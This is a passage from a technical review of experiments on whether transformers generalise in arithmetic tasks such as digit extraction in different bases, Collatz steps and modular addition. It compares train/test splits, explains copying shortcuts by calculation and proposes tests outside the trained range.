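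Converting from base 4 to base 2 shows why such cases can be easy. Each base-4 digit turns into two binary digits independently of the others, so 3 always becomes 11. But in converting from base 3 to base 2, even the last binary digit depends on every input digit. This fits Gomezjurado Gonzalez's finding that networks need fewer examples when each output digit depends on only a few input digits.

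The three experiments differ in too many ways for their scores to be compared directly.

| | Darade and Thorat | Gomezjurado Gonzalez | Charton and Narayanan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Report one digit in a given base | Compute one Collatz step | Write every digit in a new base |
| Choice of base | Changes from query to query | Fixed for each network | Input and output bases fixed for each network |
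| Largest number | 999 | 200,000 | 10^12 |
| Share of the range in training | 96.6% of pairs | 0.2% to 3.7% of numbers for 90% accuracy | At most 0.07% of numbers |
| Type of transformer | Decoder only | Encoder and decoder | Encoder and decoder |

An encoder is a stack of layers that processes the whole input before the decoder starts writing the answer. Gomezjurado Gonzalez used six layers in each, while Charton and Narayanan used four encoder layers and one decoder layer in their main experiments.

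The shares of the range covered in training are especially easy to misread. The base-conversion networks had the smallest share, but each trained on more than a million times as many numbers as the base-6 Collatz networks needed. Most of the base-conversion networks still failed, so the number of examples was not the only obstacle.

A direct test for digit extraction would train the same network on the same task with fewer pairs. With 5% of the pairs, for example, the network would see about 50 numbers in each base. If it still answered nearly all unseen pairs correctly, filling small gaps between neighbouring numbers would no longer be a good explanation. Darade and Thorat did not report results for smaller training sets.

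### Systematic failures behind a high average

Even low coverage and a high score together do not show that a network has learned a general method. Charton and Narayanan's main experiment is a clear counterexample. Its task, the long Collatz step, has two loops:

1. While the number n is odd, replace it with (3n + 1)/2.
2. While it is even, halve it.

Starting from 7, the first loop runs three times, giving 11, 17 and 26, and the second runs once, giving the answer, 13. The number of repetitions depends on the starting number, and long loops are rare. Half of all odd numbers go through the first loop only once, a quarter go through it twice, and the share halves with each further repetition.

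Each network was trained on about 300 million odd numbers up to 10^12, or 0.06% of the odd numbers in that range. The best networks, using bases 16, 24 and 32, got 99.7% of a random test set right. Since almost none of the test numbers had appeared in training, memorisation cannot explain the score.

The errors in the remaining 0.3% followed a clear pattern. In base 32, the network made 265 mistakes on 100,000 test numbers. It failed on every number that needed more than nine repetitions of the first loop, and these accounted for 212 of the mistakes. Another 39 were on numbers that needed exactly nine.

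The network in base 24 never succeeded when the first loop had to run 11 times or more. At least 11 runs are needed for every number that is one less than a multiple of 2,048, including numbers as small as 2,047. Only about 1 in 1,000 odd numbers meets this condition, so failing on all of them lowers average accuracy by just 0.1 percentage points.

Most wrong answers came from doing the right calculation the wrong number of times. The networks had learned the arithmetic for the loop lengths that were common in training, and they applied a shorter loop when an input required a longer one. Charton and Narayanan conclude that none of their networks learned an algorithm valid for all inputs. In the terms used here, each had learned a bounded solution that failed on some inputs within the trained range.

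The same could happen in digit extraction. A network that got every query about positions 8 and 9 wrong would, by calculation, still score 98.6% on the full set of queries, and it could score 100% on a test without base 2. Darade and Thorat observed too few mistakes to reveal such a pattern. Their figures for the two answer characters suggest that about nine of the ten mistakes were wrong only in the second character.

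An earlier experiment shows how a model can score highly by learning a short list of cases. Charton (2023), in *Learning the Greatest Common Divisor*, trained transformers to find the largest number that divides two numbers, both up to a million. With numbers written in base 30, the model answered 94.7% of random test questions correctly, but it could correctly produce only 27 of the answers from 1 to 100.

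The network had learned a list of divisors built from 2, 3 and 5, the prime factors of 30, and it output the largest number on the list that divided both inputs. For 42 and 70, whose greatest common divisor is 14, this method gives 2, because 7 is not on the list. The average was high because small divisors are common. A network that always output 1 would be right on about 61% of random questions.

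Charton exposed the gap with a second test set in which every answer from 1 to 100 was about equally common. A similar test for digit extraction would weight each combination of base and digit position equally. A failure at position 9 in base 2 would then count as much as a failure at position 0 in base 16, and separate scores for each combination would show where the model failed.

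## Solutions that reuse related training examples

A network that has not stored the answer to a question may have stored the answers to related ones, such as the digits of a neighbouring number. If the training set includes these related questions, a high score on the held-out ones could come from either copying or calculation.

### Copying digits from other numbers

A count for base 16 shows how high a score copying can reach. Suppose that, for each number N, a table contains the digits of every other number from 0 to 999, padded with leading zeros. The scores below are calculated, not measured on a trained network.

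| Copying rule | Right answers out of 3,728 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Every digit from N − 1 | 2,662 | 71.4% |
| The ones digit from N − 16 or N + 16, the others from N − 1 | 3,662 | 98.2% |
| As above, but position 1 from N − 256 or N + 256 | 3,725 | 99.9% |

The first rule always gets the ones digit wrong, because consecutive numbers never have the same ones digit. These errors make up 1,000 of its 1,066 mistakes. It also gets position 1 wrong at the 62 multiples of 16 from 16 to 992, and position 2 wrong at 256, 512 and 768. The remaining mistake is at position 1 of the number 0, which has no predecessor in the table.

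The other two rules work because digits repeat. Adding B^(D+1) to N adds B to N / B^D, and taking the result mod B removes that B, so the digit at position D repeats every B^(D+1) numbers. In base 16, the ones digit repeats every 16 numbers and the digit at position 1 every 256. For example, 447 in base 16 has the digits 1, 11 and 15. The third rule copies the 15 from 431, the 11 from 191 and the 1 from 446.

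Position 2 repeats only every 4,096 numbers, so the table never has a number one period away. The third rule therefore still fails at 256, 512 and 768. A random set of 100 test numbers would have a 73% chance of including none of these three, in which case the rule would score 100%.

The same approach works in the other bases. It copies each digit from a number one period away, or from N − 1 if the range contains no such number. Its calculated score ranges from 99.1% in base 30 to 99.99% in base 2. Over all 119,628 queries, it makes 200 mistakes, a score of 99.83%. This equals the mean score Darade and Thorat found when they tested trained networks on a much smaller set of queries. The match is a coincidence, but the calculation shows that copying could produce a score that high.

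A real training set would lack about 100 numbers in each test base. These gaps would matter little for the ones digit, because every number up to 999 shares its ones digit in base 16 with at least 61 others, and any of them could supply the digit.

These rules contain part of the arithmetic, because the periods 16 and 256 are powers of the base. A network would have to learn these periods and find the right number to copy from. The rules fail when the table lacks an entry they need to copy. They still get 1,000 right, because its digits 8, 14 and 3 can be copied from 984, 744 and 999. They fail at 1,001, because position 2 has to come from 1,000, which is not in the table. From 1,016 onwards they cannot copy the ones digit either. A correct answer at 1,000 would therefore not rule out copying.

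A network that could repeat the step, going from 1,016 to 1,000 and then to 984, could find the ones digit of any number. Within the trained range, its answers would match those of the single-step rule. The calculation shows only that the score is consistent with copying digits in this way, and it is not evidence that Darade and Thorat's networks do so.

### Related bases

Copying can also work between bases. For example, 255 is 3333 in base 4, and its base 16 digits can be found from these digits alone by grouping them in twos. Each group is worth 4 × 3 + 3 = 15, so both base 16 digits are 15.

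The same is true whenever two bases are powers of the same number. For example, bases 4 and 8 both group binary digits, in twos and in threes. Among the bases from 2 to 30, nine belong to such families:

- 2, 4, 8 and 16
- 3, 9 and 27
- 5 and 25

For a test pair in one of the nine bases, the intersection split usually leaves a relative in training. It removes a test number only in the test bases, so 255 in base 16 has a relative in training unless bases 2, 4 and 8 are all test bases too. If the five test bases were chosen at random, a test pair in base 16 would have a relative in training 99.9% of the time, compared with 98% for base 9 and 86% for base 25. On average, about 31% of test pairs would be in one of the nine bases.

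Transformers can learn to convert between some related bases when they train on that task, as the eight successful models in *Transformers know more than they can tell* did. Those models received the digits in the original base as input. In digit extraction, the prompt contains 255 in decimal, so a network would have to recall the number's base-4 digits from training before it could group them. This makes the leak harder to exploit than the one in the mirrored sums described earlier, where the two questions contain the same numbers.

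Some answers also leak between bases outside these families, because a number's ones digit in one base determines its ones digit in any base that divides the first. For instance, 999 ends in 15 in base 24, so it ends in 3 in base 12 and in 7 in base 8. Every base from 2 to 15 has a larger multiple in the trained range, so the ones digit could come from a larger base for 14 of the 29 bases.

The decimal digits in the prompt help in the same way. In base 10, the network only has to pick out a digit of the input. In bases 2, 4, 5, 20 and 25, which divide 100, the ones digit depends only on the last two decimal digits. For example, 37, 137, 237 and 437 all have a ones digit of 12 in base 25. A network could learn the 100 possible two-digit decimal endings as separate cases, and the training data would contain up to ten examples of each.

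Charton's greatest-common-divisor models seem to have used the last digits too. With numbers written in base 2, they could correctly produce only the powers of 2 from 1 to 64, and the number of zeros at the end of a binary number shows which of these divide it.

To measure how much related bases help, researchers could train two networks without 100 chosen numbers in base 16, then test both on those numbers. For the first network, they would also remove the numbers from training in the related bases 2, 4 and 8. For the second, they would remove them in three unrelated bases, such as 7, 11 and 13. If the first network scored clearly lower, the related bases had helped. Numbers have more digits in base 2 than in base 7, so the researchers would also need to give both networks the same number of training queries.

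### Removing a square of pairs

A block split takes away the nearest training examples. It removes a contiguous region of inputs, so that most test inputs have no close training neighbours. In 2024, Hu and colleagues applied this idea to five tasks with two inputs, a and b, using a method they called Leave-Square-Out:

- ordinary addition of numbers from 0 to 99
- addition modulo 113
- addition of numbers written in base 9
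- calculating a + 2b + 3
- a word problem that asks how many chickens and rabbits are on a farm, given the number of heads and legs

Hu and colleagues mainly used GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, and GPT-2-medium, which has 355 million. Both had already been trained on general text, and the researchers fine-tuned them, or trained them further, on each task. In the basic experiment, the test set was a square of 441 pairs out of about 10,000. For ordinary addition, it contained every pair in which both numbers were from 40 to 60.

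When trained on a random 70% of the pairs, the models reached 100% accuracy on all the tasks. With the square removed, they trained on more than 95% of the pairs but failed on many of the test pairs. They usually got pairs near the edge of the square right and those near the centre wrong, which left a hole in a map of their accuracy.

GPT-2 got every test pair right when the square had a side length of 10, and its accuracy fell as the square grew. The hole also appeared when Hu and colleagues moved the square, when they extended the range of numbers to 500 and enlarged the square in proportion, and when they repeated training examples so that every number was equally common. The hole therefore did not depend on one particular position or on some numbers being rarer in the training data.

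Hu and colleagues present most of these results as maps, but they give exact figures for two larger models on addition in base 9. They trained Llama-2-7B, a language model with about 7 billion weights, from scratch and fine-tuned GPT-3.5, a larger commercial model.

| Model | Accuracy with a random split | Accuracy inside the square |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, trained from scratch | 92% | 30.2% |
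| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned | 99.98% | 97.51% |

The two rows are not directly comparable because GPT-3.5 worked with numbers up to 699 and its square was much larger, containing 18.5% of all pairs.

Hu and colleagues also repeated the test in a setting where grokking occurs. They trained five one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59, leaving out a square with a side length of 16, about 8% of the table. The same kind of network reaches 100% accuracy when trained on a random 80% of the table. Here, holes of wrong answers appeared in the square even though training covered 92% of the table. Hu and colleagues show this result only as maps, so the size of the drop in accuracy is unclear.

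Other researchers have since reused the method to compare an ordinary transformer with FANformer, a variant designed to model periodic patterns (*Reasoning is Periodicity?*, 2025). They used the same square of 441 pairs, on a linear function and on modular addition. Such a comparison would also suit digit extraction, where every digit repeats with a fixed period.

### Whether the holes show case-based reasoning

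Hu and colleagues conclude that transformers do arithmetic by "case-based reasoning", meaning that they depend on similar training examples. They don't claim that the models look up stored cases. They test for this dependence by removing certain examples from training and checking whether the model then fails. A model that reasons by rules should do equally well whichever examples are removed, as long as the remaining ones contain everything it needs to learn the rule.

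That condition is hard to meet with a square. To add two-digit numbers column by column, a model needs to know the result for each pair of digits, with and without a carry. All 400 sums in which both tens digits are 4 or 5 fall inside the square from 40 to 60, so the training set contains no sum with a 4 in both tens places. A model that had learned column addition from examples could still fail on such a sum because it had never trained on adding 4 and 4 in the tens column.

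One of Hu and colleagues' own experiments supports this explanation. They trained the models to write out each step of an addition before giving the answer, a format called a scratchpad. Accuracy rose greatly for squares with a side length of 20 or more, and the remaining failures formed triangles. For example, the model got 42 + 43 right but failed on 47 + 48, which requires 4 + 4 + 1 in the tens column. It could learn 4 + 4 from the ones column, but a carry never enters that column, so no training example contained 4 + 4 + 1.

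Hu and colleagues see this as further evidence that the models do not use rules, because the models repeated steps they had seen and did not extend them. But they also define a rule-based method as one that needs only a finite set of basic steps that a reasonable training set can easily cover. Column addition has 200 such steps, one for each pair of digits with and without a carry. A model that can perform all but a few of them is close to meeting the definition. The experiment does show that the model did not learn the missing steps from the others.

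Llama-2-7B's errors fit the same explanation. In a larger test, Hu and colleagues trained it on addition with numbers from 0 to 699, written in base 9, and held out the pairs in which both numbers were between 280 and 420. The model usually failed on held-out pairs in which both base-9 numbers began with 4. In base 9, it correctly gave 788 for 400 + 388 but gave 500 instead of 800 for 400 + 400.

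The base-9 numbers 388 and 400 are 323 and 324 in decimal, so they are almost equally far from the edge of the square. If distance from the training examples determined accuracy, the model should have done about equally well on both sums. But every number with a 4 in the hundreds place lies inside the square, while some with a 3 lie outside it. The model had therefore trained on sums where one number had a 4 in the hundreds place and the other had a 3, but never on sums where both had a 4. Hu and colleagues instead suggest that the model treated 400 as close to 388 and failed to track the difference between them.

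A model can still succeed when steps are missing from its fine-tuning data if it has learned them elsewhere. In the GPT-3.5 test, by calculation, about 65% of the pairs in the square had hundreds digits that never occurred together in the fine-tuning data. The model still got 97.51% of its sampled test pairs right, presumably with help from its earlier training. Hu and colleagues emphasise the remaining gap between the error rates of 2.5% in the square and 0.02% with a random split.

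Earlier training also helped Llama-2-7B. When Hu and colleagues fine-tuned it on base 9, there was no obvious hole, but the hole returned when they replaced the digits 0 to 8 with the letters A to I. They argue that the earlier training had taught the model patterns suited to ordinary digits but no general ability to learn rules. They also note that the absence of a hole does not prove that a model follows rules, because the model might still depend on examples outside the square.

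The missing-step explanation works less well for the small networks trained on addition modulo 59. Each number has its own symbol, so there are no columns or carries. It is also unclear what "similar cases" means. The square covers the numbers from 21 to 37, which look like neighbours only because of their names. If every number were doubled modulo 59, the task would be the same with different labels, but the square would cover the even numbers from 42 to 58 and the odd numbers from 1 to 15. The network starts with random vectors for the symbols, so nothing makes it treat 28 as closer to 29 than to 50.

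Every Leave-Square-Out test on two numbers is also an intersection split, because a pair is in the test set only if both numbers are on the same list of consecutive values. The modulo-59 result therefore shows that some choices of list make an intersection split difficult. Leaving out a square also removes mirrored pairs, since the square contains b + a whenever it contains a + b. The missing mirrors alone are unlikely to explain the holes, because the networks of Kumar and Sankaranarayanan reached about 99% without mirrors after training on only 55% of the table.

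### Hiding a pattern whose neighbours give the wrong answer

Another way to test for copying is to leave the most similar examples in training but choose test questions for which copying their answers would be wrong. Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, did this with a cellular automaton, a row of cells that are each 0 or 1 and all change together according to a fixed rule. Under the rule Gray used, a cell becomes 1 if an odd number of cells among itself and its two neighbours are 1, and otherwise becomes 0. This is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the three cells.

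Three cells have eight possible patterns, and changing any one cell changes the result. For example, 011 gives 0, while 111, 001 and 010 all give 1. A method that copied the answer from the most similar pattern would get 011 wrong if 011 was missing from its data. Gray proves that several standard methods based on similarity fail this way.

Gray trained a two-layer transformer on rows of 101 cells over four updates. Gray excluded a cell's next value from the training signal wherever the hidden pattern occurred, so the network received only indirect evidence about that pattern. Each of the network's predictions became the input for the next one, so a wrong value for the hidden pattern would cause mistakes in nearby visible cells one update later, and training would then correct them.

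This indirect evidence was enough to determine the answer. Gray checked with an equation solver and found that one update never determined the hidden values, while two updates always did. "Never seen" in the paper's title therefore means that the network had no direct examples of the pattern's result, although the training data did contain indirect evidence of it.

Gray's main result is that the network recovered the rule in 47 of 60 runs. The abstract calls these "47/60 converged runs", but the 60 include the 13 runs that failed. The 60 runs were ten runs of 220 epochs on each of the six hidden patterns for which no run had succeeded after 50 epochs. In the original 80 runs, which lasted 50 epochs and covered all eight patterns, only 8 succeeded.

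A run counted as a success if the network got at least 70% of the hidden cases right, so "recovered" does not always mean that it learned the rule perfectly. Mean accuracy over the 60 runs was 71.5%. The 47 successful runs averaged at most about 91%, the figure if the 13 failed runs all scored zero. Two independently trained networks reached 100%.

The correct answer for a hidden pattern is a single bit, so random guessing would be right half the time. But early in training these networks strongly favoured the wrong bit, as expected if they relied on similar patterns. Mean accuracy on the hidden patterns was only 10.6% after 50 epochs, so the later successes are hard to explain as lucky guesses.

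A second experiment is closer to digit extraction because it withholds a combination of familiar parts. Gray trained a transformer on chains of two operations on integers, such as XOR followed by OR. The network received five integers and had to identify the operations and write out the calculation. The seven operations made 49 ordered pairs, and Gray held out one pair at a time and trained on the other 48.

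The transformer's mean accuracy on the held-out pairs was 41.8%, and the averages for individual pairs ranged from 9.2% to 73.2%. It scored 88% to 94% on pairs it had trained on. Two comparison methods, one of which copied from the nearest examples, scored zero on every held-out pair. Another method, which estimated each operation from the training data and then tried every combination, scored at least 99% on the seven pairs for which Gray gives its results. The training data therefore contained nearly all the information needed to solve the held-out pairs, but the transformer used only part of it.

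Gray's results refute the general claim that transformers can only copy or interpolate between similar examples. Gray describes the results as a proof of possibility, and they do not show that a given transformer does more than copy or interpolate. They are therefore compatible with Hu and colleagues' findings about particular models.

### Applying these tests to digit extraction

A block split for digit extraction could withhold the numbers from 400 to 499 in five bases, giving 500 test pairs, as many as in each of Darade and Thorat's test sets. Most test numbers would then have no immediate neighbour in training with the same base, but a network could still copy digits from more distant numbers. In base 16, for example, it could copy the ones digit from a number 112 away and position 1 from a number 256 away. It could copy position 2 from 399, because that digit is 1 for every number from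 256 to 511.

The test would be more informative in a large base. In base 30, the only numbers up to 999 with the digit 14 at position 1 are those from 420 to 449. All 30 are inside the block, so the network would have no training example of that answer at that position in base 30. If it still answered correctly, it could not have copied the digit from another number in the same base.

A design closer to Gray's would withhold all 62 numbers with the ones digit 15 in base 16, including 447. Their immediate neighbours end in 14 and 0, so copying from either would give the wrong ones digit. The training data would still include 15 as a ones digit in larger bases, and at position 1 in base 16.

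The table shows which related examples would stay in training for the test pair of 447 and base 16.

| Pairs withheld | 446 in base 16 | Another number with ones digit 15 in base 16 | 447 in base 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered test numbers in five random bases | Usually | Yes | Usually |
| Scattered test numbers in bases 2, 4, 8 and 16 | Usually | Yes | No |
| 400 to 499 in base 16 | No | Yes | Yes |
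| Every number with ones digit 15 in base 16 | Yes | No | Yes |

Each design leaves at least one kind of related example in training. Researchers could combine the second and fourth by withholding those 62 numbers in bases 2, 4, 8 and 16. The network then could not copy the ones digit from a neighbouring number, a number one period away or a base in the same family.

A high score on this test would be strong evidence that the network had learned something about ones digits that carries over from other bases. A low score would be less informative, because the network could fit every training example perfectly and still give a ones digit other than 15 for 447 in base 16. Nothing in the base-16 training data would correct that mistake. In Gray's main experiment, by contrast, later updates determined the hidden answers, so training pushed the network to correct its mistakes.

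## Tests outside the trained range

All the digit-extraction tests described so far use numbers up to 999 and bases up to 30. Within those limits, a solution that works only in that range gives the same answers as a general procedure. Range extrapolation, testing on numbers, bases or digit positions beyond those used in training, can distinguish the two. Darade and Thorat report no test of this kind, but their task is easy to extend.

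The number 4,096 makes a good test question. It equals 16³, so its digit at position 3 in base 16 is 1. Numbers up to 999 are too small to have a nonzero digit there. By calculation, the trained range contains 744 queries about position 3 in base 16, all with the answer 00. A network that had learned to always answer 00 for this position in base 16 would do so for 4,096 as well, while one that had learned the formula would answer 01.

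### Preparing a network for larger numbers

Darade and Thorat's network cannot be tested on longer numbers in the prompt format it was trained on. Its prompts have three number digits, and a fourth would move the O marker to an unfamiliar position.

The network might also get the place values wrong. In training, the first digit after the N marker was always the hundreds digit, so the network never learned to treat the 4 in 4096 as four thousands. A wrong answer would therefore be weak evidence about its ability to do arithmetic.

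A fair test needs a new network, trained with a longer format. The number field could have five characters, with zeros in front of shorter numbers, so that 255 becomes 00255. The position field would need two characters, because 9,999 has 14 digits in base 2. The test question and its answer would then take 16 tokens:

`N 0 4 0 9 6 B 1 6 D 0 3 O 0 1 E`

Every training example would have this length, so training would update every position embedding. The new network should first match the original score on unseen pairs up to 999. If it did worse there, a poor result on larger numbers would be hard to interpret.

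Padding alone is not enough. If training stopped at 999, the first two places of the number field would always contain 0, and the network could not learn what a 4 in the thousands place means. The training data has to include every digit in every place without revealing the test answers.

One test is to train on larger numbers in only some bases. For example, training could include numbers up to 9,999 in most bases but stop at 999 in base 16 and the related bases 2, 4 and 8. The network could then learn the value of the thousands digit from bases such as 7 and 11, and would have to apply it in base 16. This is a milder test than stopping at 999 in every base, because the network has trained on the larger numbers in other bases.

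A network could still get some answers right by interpolating between neighbouring bases. For 6,000, the digit at position 3 is 1 in bases 15, 16 and 17. From 3,375 to 4,912, however, the digit is 1 in base 15 and 0 in base 17, and in base 16 it changes from 0 to 1 at 4,096. Testing both 4,095 and 4,096 would therefore be more informative than testing two random numbers.

### A graded set of tests

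The table lists five tests, each of which extends a different part of the task.

| What is new | Training set | Example of a test query | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|
| A base inside the range | Numbers to 999 in every base except 17 | 437 in base 17, position 0: 12 | Few bases to learn from |
| Larger numbers of the same length | Numbers to 499 | 600 in base 16, position 2: 02 | Hundreds digits 5 to 9 never appear in training |
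| A larger base | Numbers to 999 in bases 2 to 30 | 67 in base 37, position 0: 30 | Some answers are outputs the network has never produced |
| A digit position | Numbers to 9,999, without position 7 in base 2 | 200 in base 2, position 7: 01 | Related bases reveal the digit |
| Longer numbers | Numbers to 999 | 4,096 in base 16, position 3: 01 | The thousands place always contains 0 in training |

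Withholding a base is the least demanding test because all the numbers appear in training. A network could pass it and still fail on numbers outside the trained range, such as 1,000.

Training on numbers up to 499 and testing on larger ones changes the size of the numbers but not their length. In base 16, 600 has the digits 2, 5 and 8. Numbers up to 499 have only 0 or 1 at position 2, so 2 is never the correct answer there during training. The network could still copy the 5 from 344 and the 8 from 488.

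A network that copied digits in this way could, by calculation, correctly answer 75.6% of the base 16 queries for numbers from 500 to 999, but it would fail at position 2 for every number from 512 upwards. Researchers should therefore separately score queries whose answers never appeared at that position in training.

The unfamiliar hundreds digit is a second possible cause of errors. Researchers could remove this cause by training on all numbers up to 999 in most bases and stopping at 499 only in base 16 and related bases.

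Larger bases need more care because they can require new outputs. Base 37 is a suitable choice because it is prime, so it shares no factor with any of the trained bases, and because the network has already seen 3 as the first character of 30 and 7 as the second character of 27. Base 32 would be less suitable because it is closely related to base 2, with each base-32 digit corresponding to five binary digits.

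The largest digit in base 30 is 29, so no two-digit training answer begins with 3. In base 37, by calculation, 189 of the 2,963 queries for numbers up to 999 have answers from 30 to 36. A network that got only these wrong would still score 93.6%. Scoring the other queries separately would show whether it can do the arithmetic when the answer is one that appeared in training.

Testing a new digit position requires larger numbers in the training set. In numbers up to 999, position 7 has a nonzero digit only in base 2. If researchers removed the base 2 queries about position 7, the remaining examples for that position would all come from base 3 and have the answer 00, which would teach the network to answer 00 to every query about position 7. With numbers up to 9,999, base 3 also supplies nonzero digits at that position, starting at 2,187. Researchers would also have to withhold the digits in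 bases 4, 8 and 16 that contain the same binary digit.

### Telling a format failure from an arithmetic failure

An arithmetic model can fail just because the input looks different, as Shintani's addition model did when given an extra leading zero. A control task can check for this by using the same longer input but requiring little or no arithmetic. If the model also fails the control task, its failure on the main task is weak evidence about its arithmetic ability.

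Digit extraction already contains such a task, since in base 10 the network only has to copy a digit from the prompt. Researchers could train the network on numbers up to 99,999 in base 10 but only up to 999 in all other bases. They would keep some five-digit numbers out of training and test the network on them in base 10.

If the network got these wrong, it would not have learned to read the longer number field. If it got them right but failed on 4,096 in base 16, the format alone would probably not explain the failure. However, the network could copy a 4 from the thousands place without having learned that it is worth 4,000. Training on larger numbers in bases such as 7 and 11 addresses this problem, because the digits in those bases have to be worked out from the number's value.

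A control task in the training data may also help with the main task. *Extrapolation by Association* (2025) tested this on addition with the digits written from right to left. Models trained only on this task struggled with numbers longer than those in training. Models also trained on longer examples of related tasks, such as adding without carrying, could add longer numbers, often up to the length of the related examples. Each model was run with five seeds.

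Something similar could happen in digit extraction if training included larger numbers in base 10. A correct answer for 4,096 in base 16 would then show that the network can carry over what it learned from one base to another, but not that it could have found the answer from numbers below 1,000 alone. To test that, researchers would need to compare networks trained with and without the larger base 10 examples.

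### Accuracy by distance from the trained range

A single score for all numbers from 1,000 to 9,999 would hide where the network starts to fail. In base 16, the task changes at several points, calculated here for a network trained on numbers up to 999.

| Numbers tested | What changes in base 16 |
|---|---|
| 1,000 to 1,015 | Each ones digit also occurs 16 lower, at a trained number |
| 1,016 to 1,023 | The number 16 lower is no longer in the trained range |
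| 1,024 to 1,255 | Position 2 has digits from 4 upwards, which never occurred there in training |
| 1,256 to 4,095 | The number 256 lower, which has the same digit at position 1, is also outside the range |
| 4,096 to 9,999 | Position 3 is no longer always zero |

If the ones digit were right up to 1,015 and wrong from 1,016, the network would probably be copying that digit from the trained number 16 lower. If position 2 first failed at 1,024, the network would probably be unable to produce a digit it had never given at that position. A first failure at 4,096 would suggest that the network always treats position 3 as zero.

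These points differ between bases. In base 7, numbers from 1,007 onwards are more than one period of the ones digit beyond the trained range, position 3 has a new digit at 1,029, and position 4 first becomes nonzero at 2,401. A format failure would be more likely to begin at 1,000 in every base, because the number gains a digit there. Comparing bases would therefore help to separate the two causes even without a control task.

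Researchers should test every number close to the boundary. The first three rows of the table contain only 256 of the 9,000 four-digit numbers, so a random sample of 500 would include about 14 of them. Almost two thirds of the sample would come from the last row.

### Results on larger numbers

Neural networks have long had trouble with numbers outside the range they were trained on. *Neural Arithmetic Logic Units* (2018) describes these failures as frequent, even for simple functions such as those that only add up counts.

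Saxton, Grefenstette and colleagues (2019), in *Analysing Mathematical Reasoning Abilities of Neural Models*, tested models separately inside and outside the trained range. Their problems came mostly from school mathematics, and they generated two million training questions for each type. The interpolation tests used the same types of question as training, and the extrapolation tests made some of those types harder, for example with larger numbers or more terms.

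A transformer with 30 million weights averaged 76% on the interpolation tests and 50% on the extrapolation tests. Only 15 types of question had an extrapolation test, so the two averages cover different problems and the gap between them does not directly measure how much accuracy fell.

The collection by Saxton and colleagues includes questions that ask for one digit of a base-10 number, such as the tens digit of 3,585,792. All the models they trained were nearly perfect at this within the trained range, and an extrapolation test uses larger numbers. Their questions on converting between bases have no extrapolation test, so the collection tests larger numbers only in base 10, where the digit can be copied from the question.

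Saxton and colleagues report that the models did well at adding and subtracting larger numbers than in training, but failed completely when they had to add a longer list of numbers than in training. The models also failed on some sums within the trained range. They gave 6 as the sum of seven ones, although training included sums of up to ten numbers.

A later experiment on modular addition shows why a network may succeed on larger numbers for one modulus and fail for another. In *Principled Understanding of Generalization for Generative Transformer Models in Arithmetic Reasoning Tasks*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained six-layer transformers to add numbers of up to four digits and give the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed modulus. Like Darade and Thorat, they used learned position embeddings. They padded numbers with leading zeros and tested the networks on inputs of up to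 nine digits.

| Modulus | Accuracy at 4 digits | Accuracy at 5 digits | Accuracy at 9 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 200 | 100% | 99.8% | 93.5% |
| 150 | 100% | 33.2% | 33.7% |
| 101 | 100% | 0.0% | 1.0% |

Xu and colleagues explain this by showing that the networks learned to ignore every digit beyond the fourth from the right. With modulus 100 this does no harm, because the ignored part is a multiple of 10,000 and leaves no remainder. With modulus 150, the ignored part leaves no remainder only about a third of the time. For a modulus p and a training length of n digits, they derive an approximate accuracy on much longer numbers:

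accuracy ≈ gcd(p, 10^n) / p

Here gcd is the greatest common divisor. The formula gives 50/150, or 33%, for modulus 150 and 1/101, or about 1%, for modulus 101. At five digits, the ignored parts of the two numbers add up to a positive multiple of 10,000 no larger than 180,000. None of these totals is divisible by 101, which explains the score of zero. The theory assumes unlimited training and predicts 100% for modulus 200, but accuracy fell to 93.5%.

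The network needs only the last two digits of each number to get a perfect score for modulus 100, so that score does not show that it can use larger numbers. The failures show that a network does not learn from padding alone to use digit places that always contained 0 in training.

The same shortcut would produce misleading scores in digit extraction. Suppose a network trained on numbers up to 999 ignored the thousands digit and treated 4,096 as 96. The table gives the calculated share of ones digits it would still get right for numbers from 1,000 to 9,999.

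| Base | Correct ones digits |
|---|---|
| 8 | 100% |
| 16 | 44% |
| 12 | 33% |
| 7 | 11% |
| 17 | 0% |

The network would also get every ones digit right in bases 2, 4, 5, 10, 20 and 25, because these bases all divide 1,000. If researchers tested only those digits, they could mistake a network that ignores part of the number for one that handles larger numbers. For 4,096 in base 16, the network would answer 06 at position 1 instead of 00, which would reveal the shortcut.

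A model can score above chance outside the trained range by using a method that covers only part of the task. *Unravelling the Logic* (Madusanka, Valentino and colleagues, 2025) reports that transformers' accuracy on numerical satisfiability problems, a type of logic problem, fell notably on unfamiliar kinds of problem but often stayed well above random guessing.

### Moduli left out of training

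The closest published counterpart to withholding a base comes from work on pseudorandom numbers, which look random but follow a fixed rule. Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025), in *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, trained transformers on sequences from linear congruential generators. These compute each number from the one before:

next number = (a × current number + c) mod m

The network receives the start of a sequence and has to predict what comes next. It does not receive the multiplier a, the increment c or the modulus m, so its only information about them comes from the sequence. In one set of experiments, the test moduli never appeared in training.

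The networks could predict sequences with unseen moduli up to 65,536, but these moduli were within the range covered in training. In the largest experiment, the network trained on 32,768 different moduli between 1,024 and 65,536. In earlier ones, the training moduli went up to 1.2 times the largest test modulus. These experiments are therefore comparable to withholding base 17 while training on bases 16 and 18, and they do not test moduli far above the trained range.

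Tao and colleagues tested only sequences with the longest possible period, equal to the modulus, so that a network could not solve them by copying. A sequence with a short period soon repeats, and a network can then predict it by copying earlier terms. In a separate experiment, a network trained only on short-period sequences failed to generalise to the test moduli.

They also found that accuracy depended mainly on the number of different moduli in training, and much less on the number of multipliers and increments. For good results, the number of training moduli had to be roughly a quarter of the test modulus or more, which is about 512 for a modulus of 2,048. This ratio may not apply to digit extraction, but it suggests that a network that fails on base 17 might do better if trained on more bases, even with the same amount of data.

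How the numbers were written also made a difference. When Tao and colleagues split numbers into base 256 digits, the network needed less of the sequence to predict moduli that were powers of 2. Base 243 digits helped with powers of 3, since 243 is 3⁵. Decimal input could similarly favour bases such as 20 and 25 in digit extraction, so researchers should also withhold bases that share no factor with 10.

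These results used a lower standard than exact accuracy close to 100%. In the largest experiment, Tao and colleagues measured how many numbers from the sequence the network needed to reach 60% accuracy.

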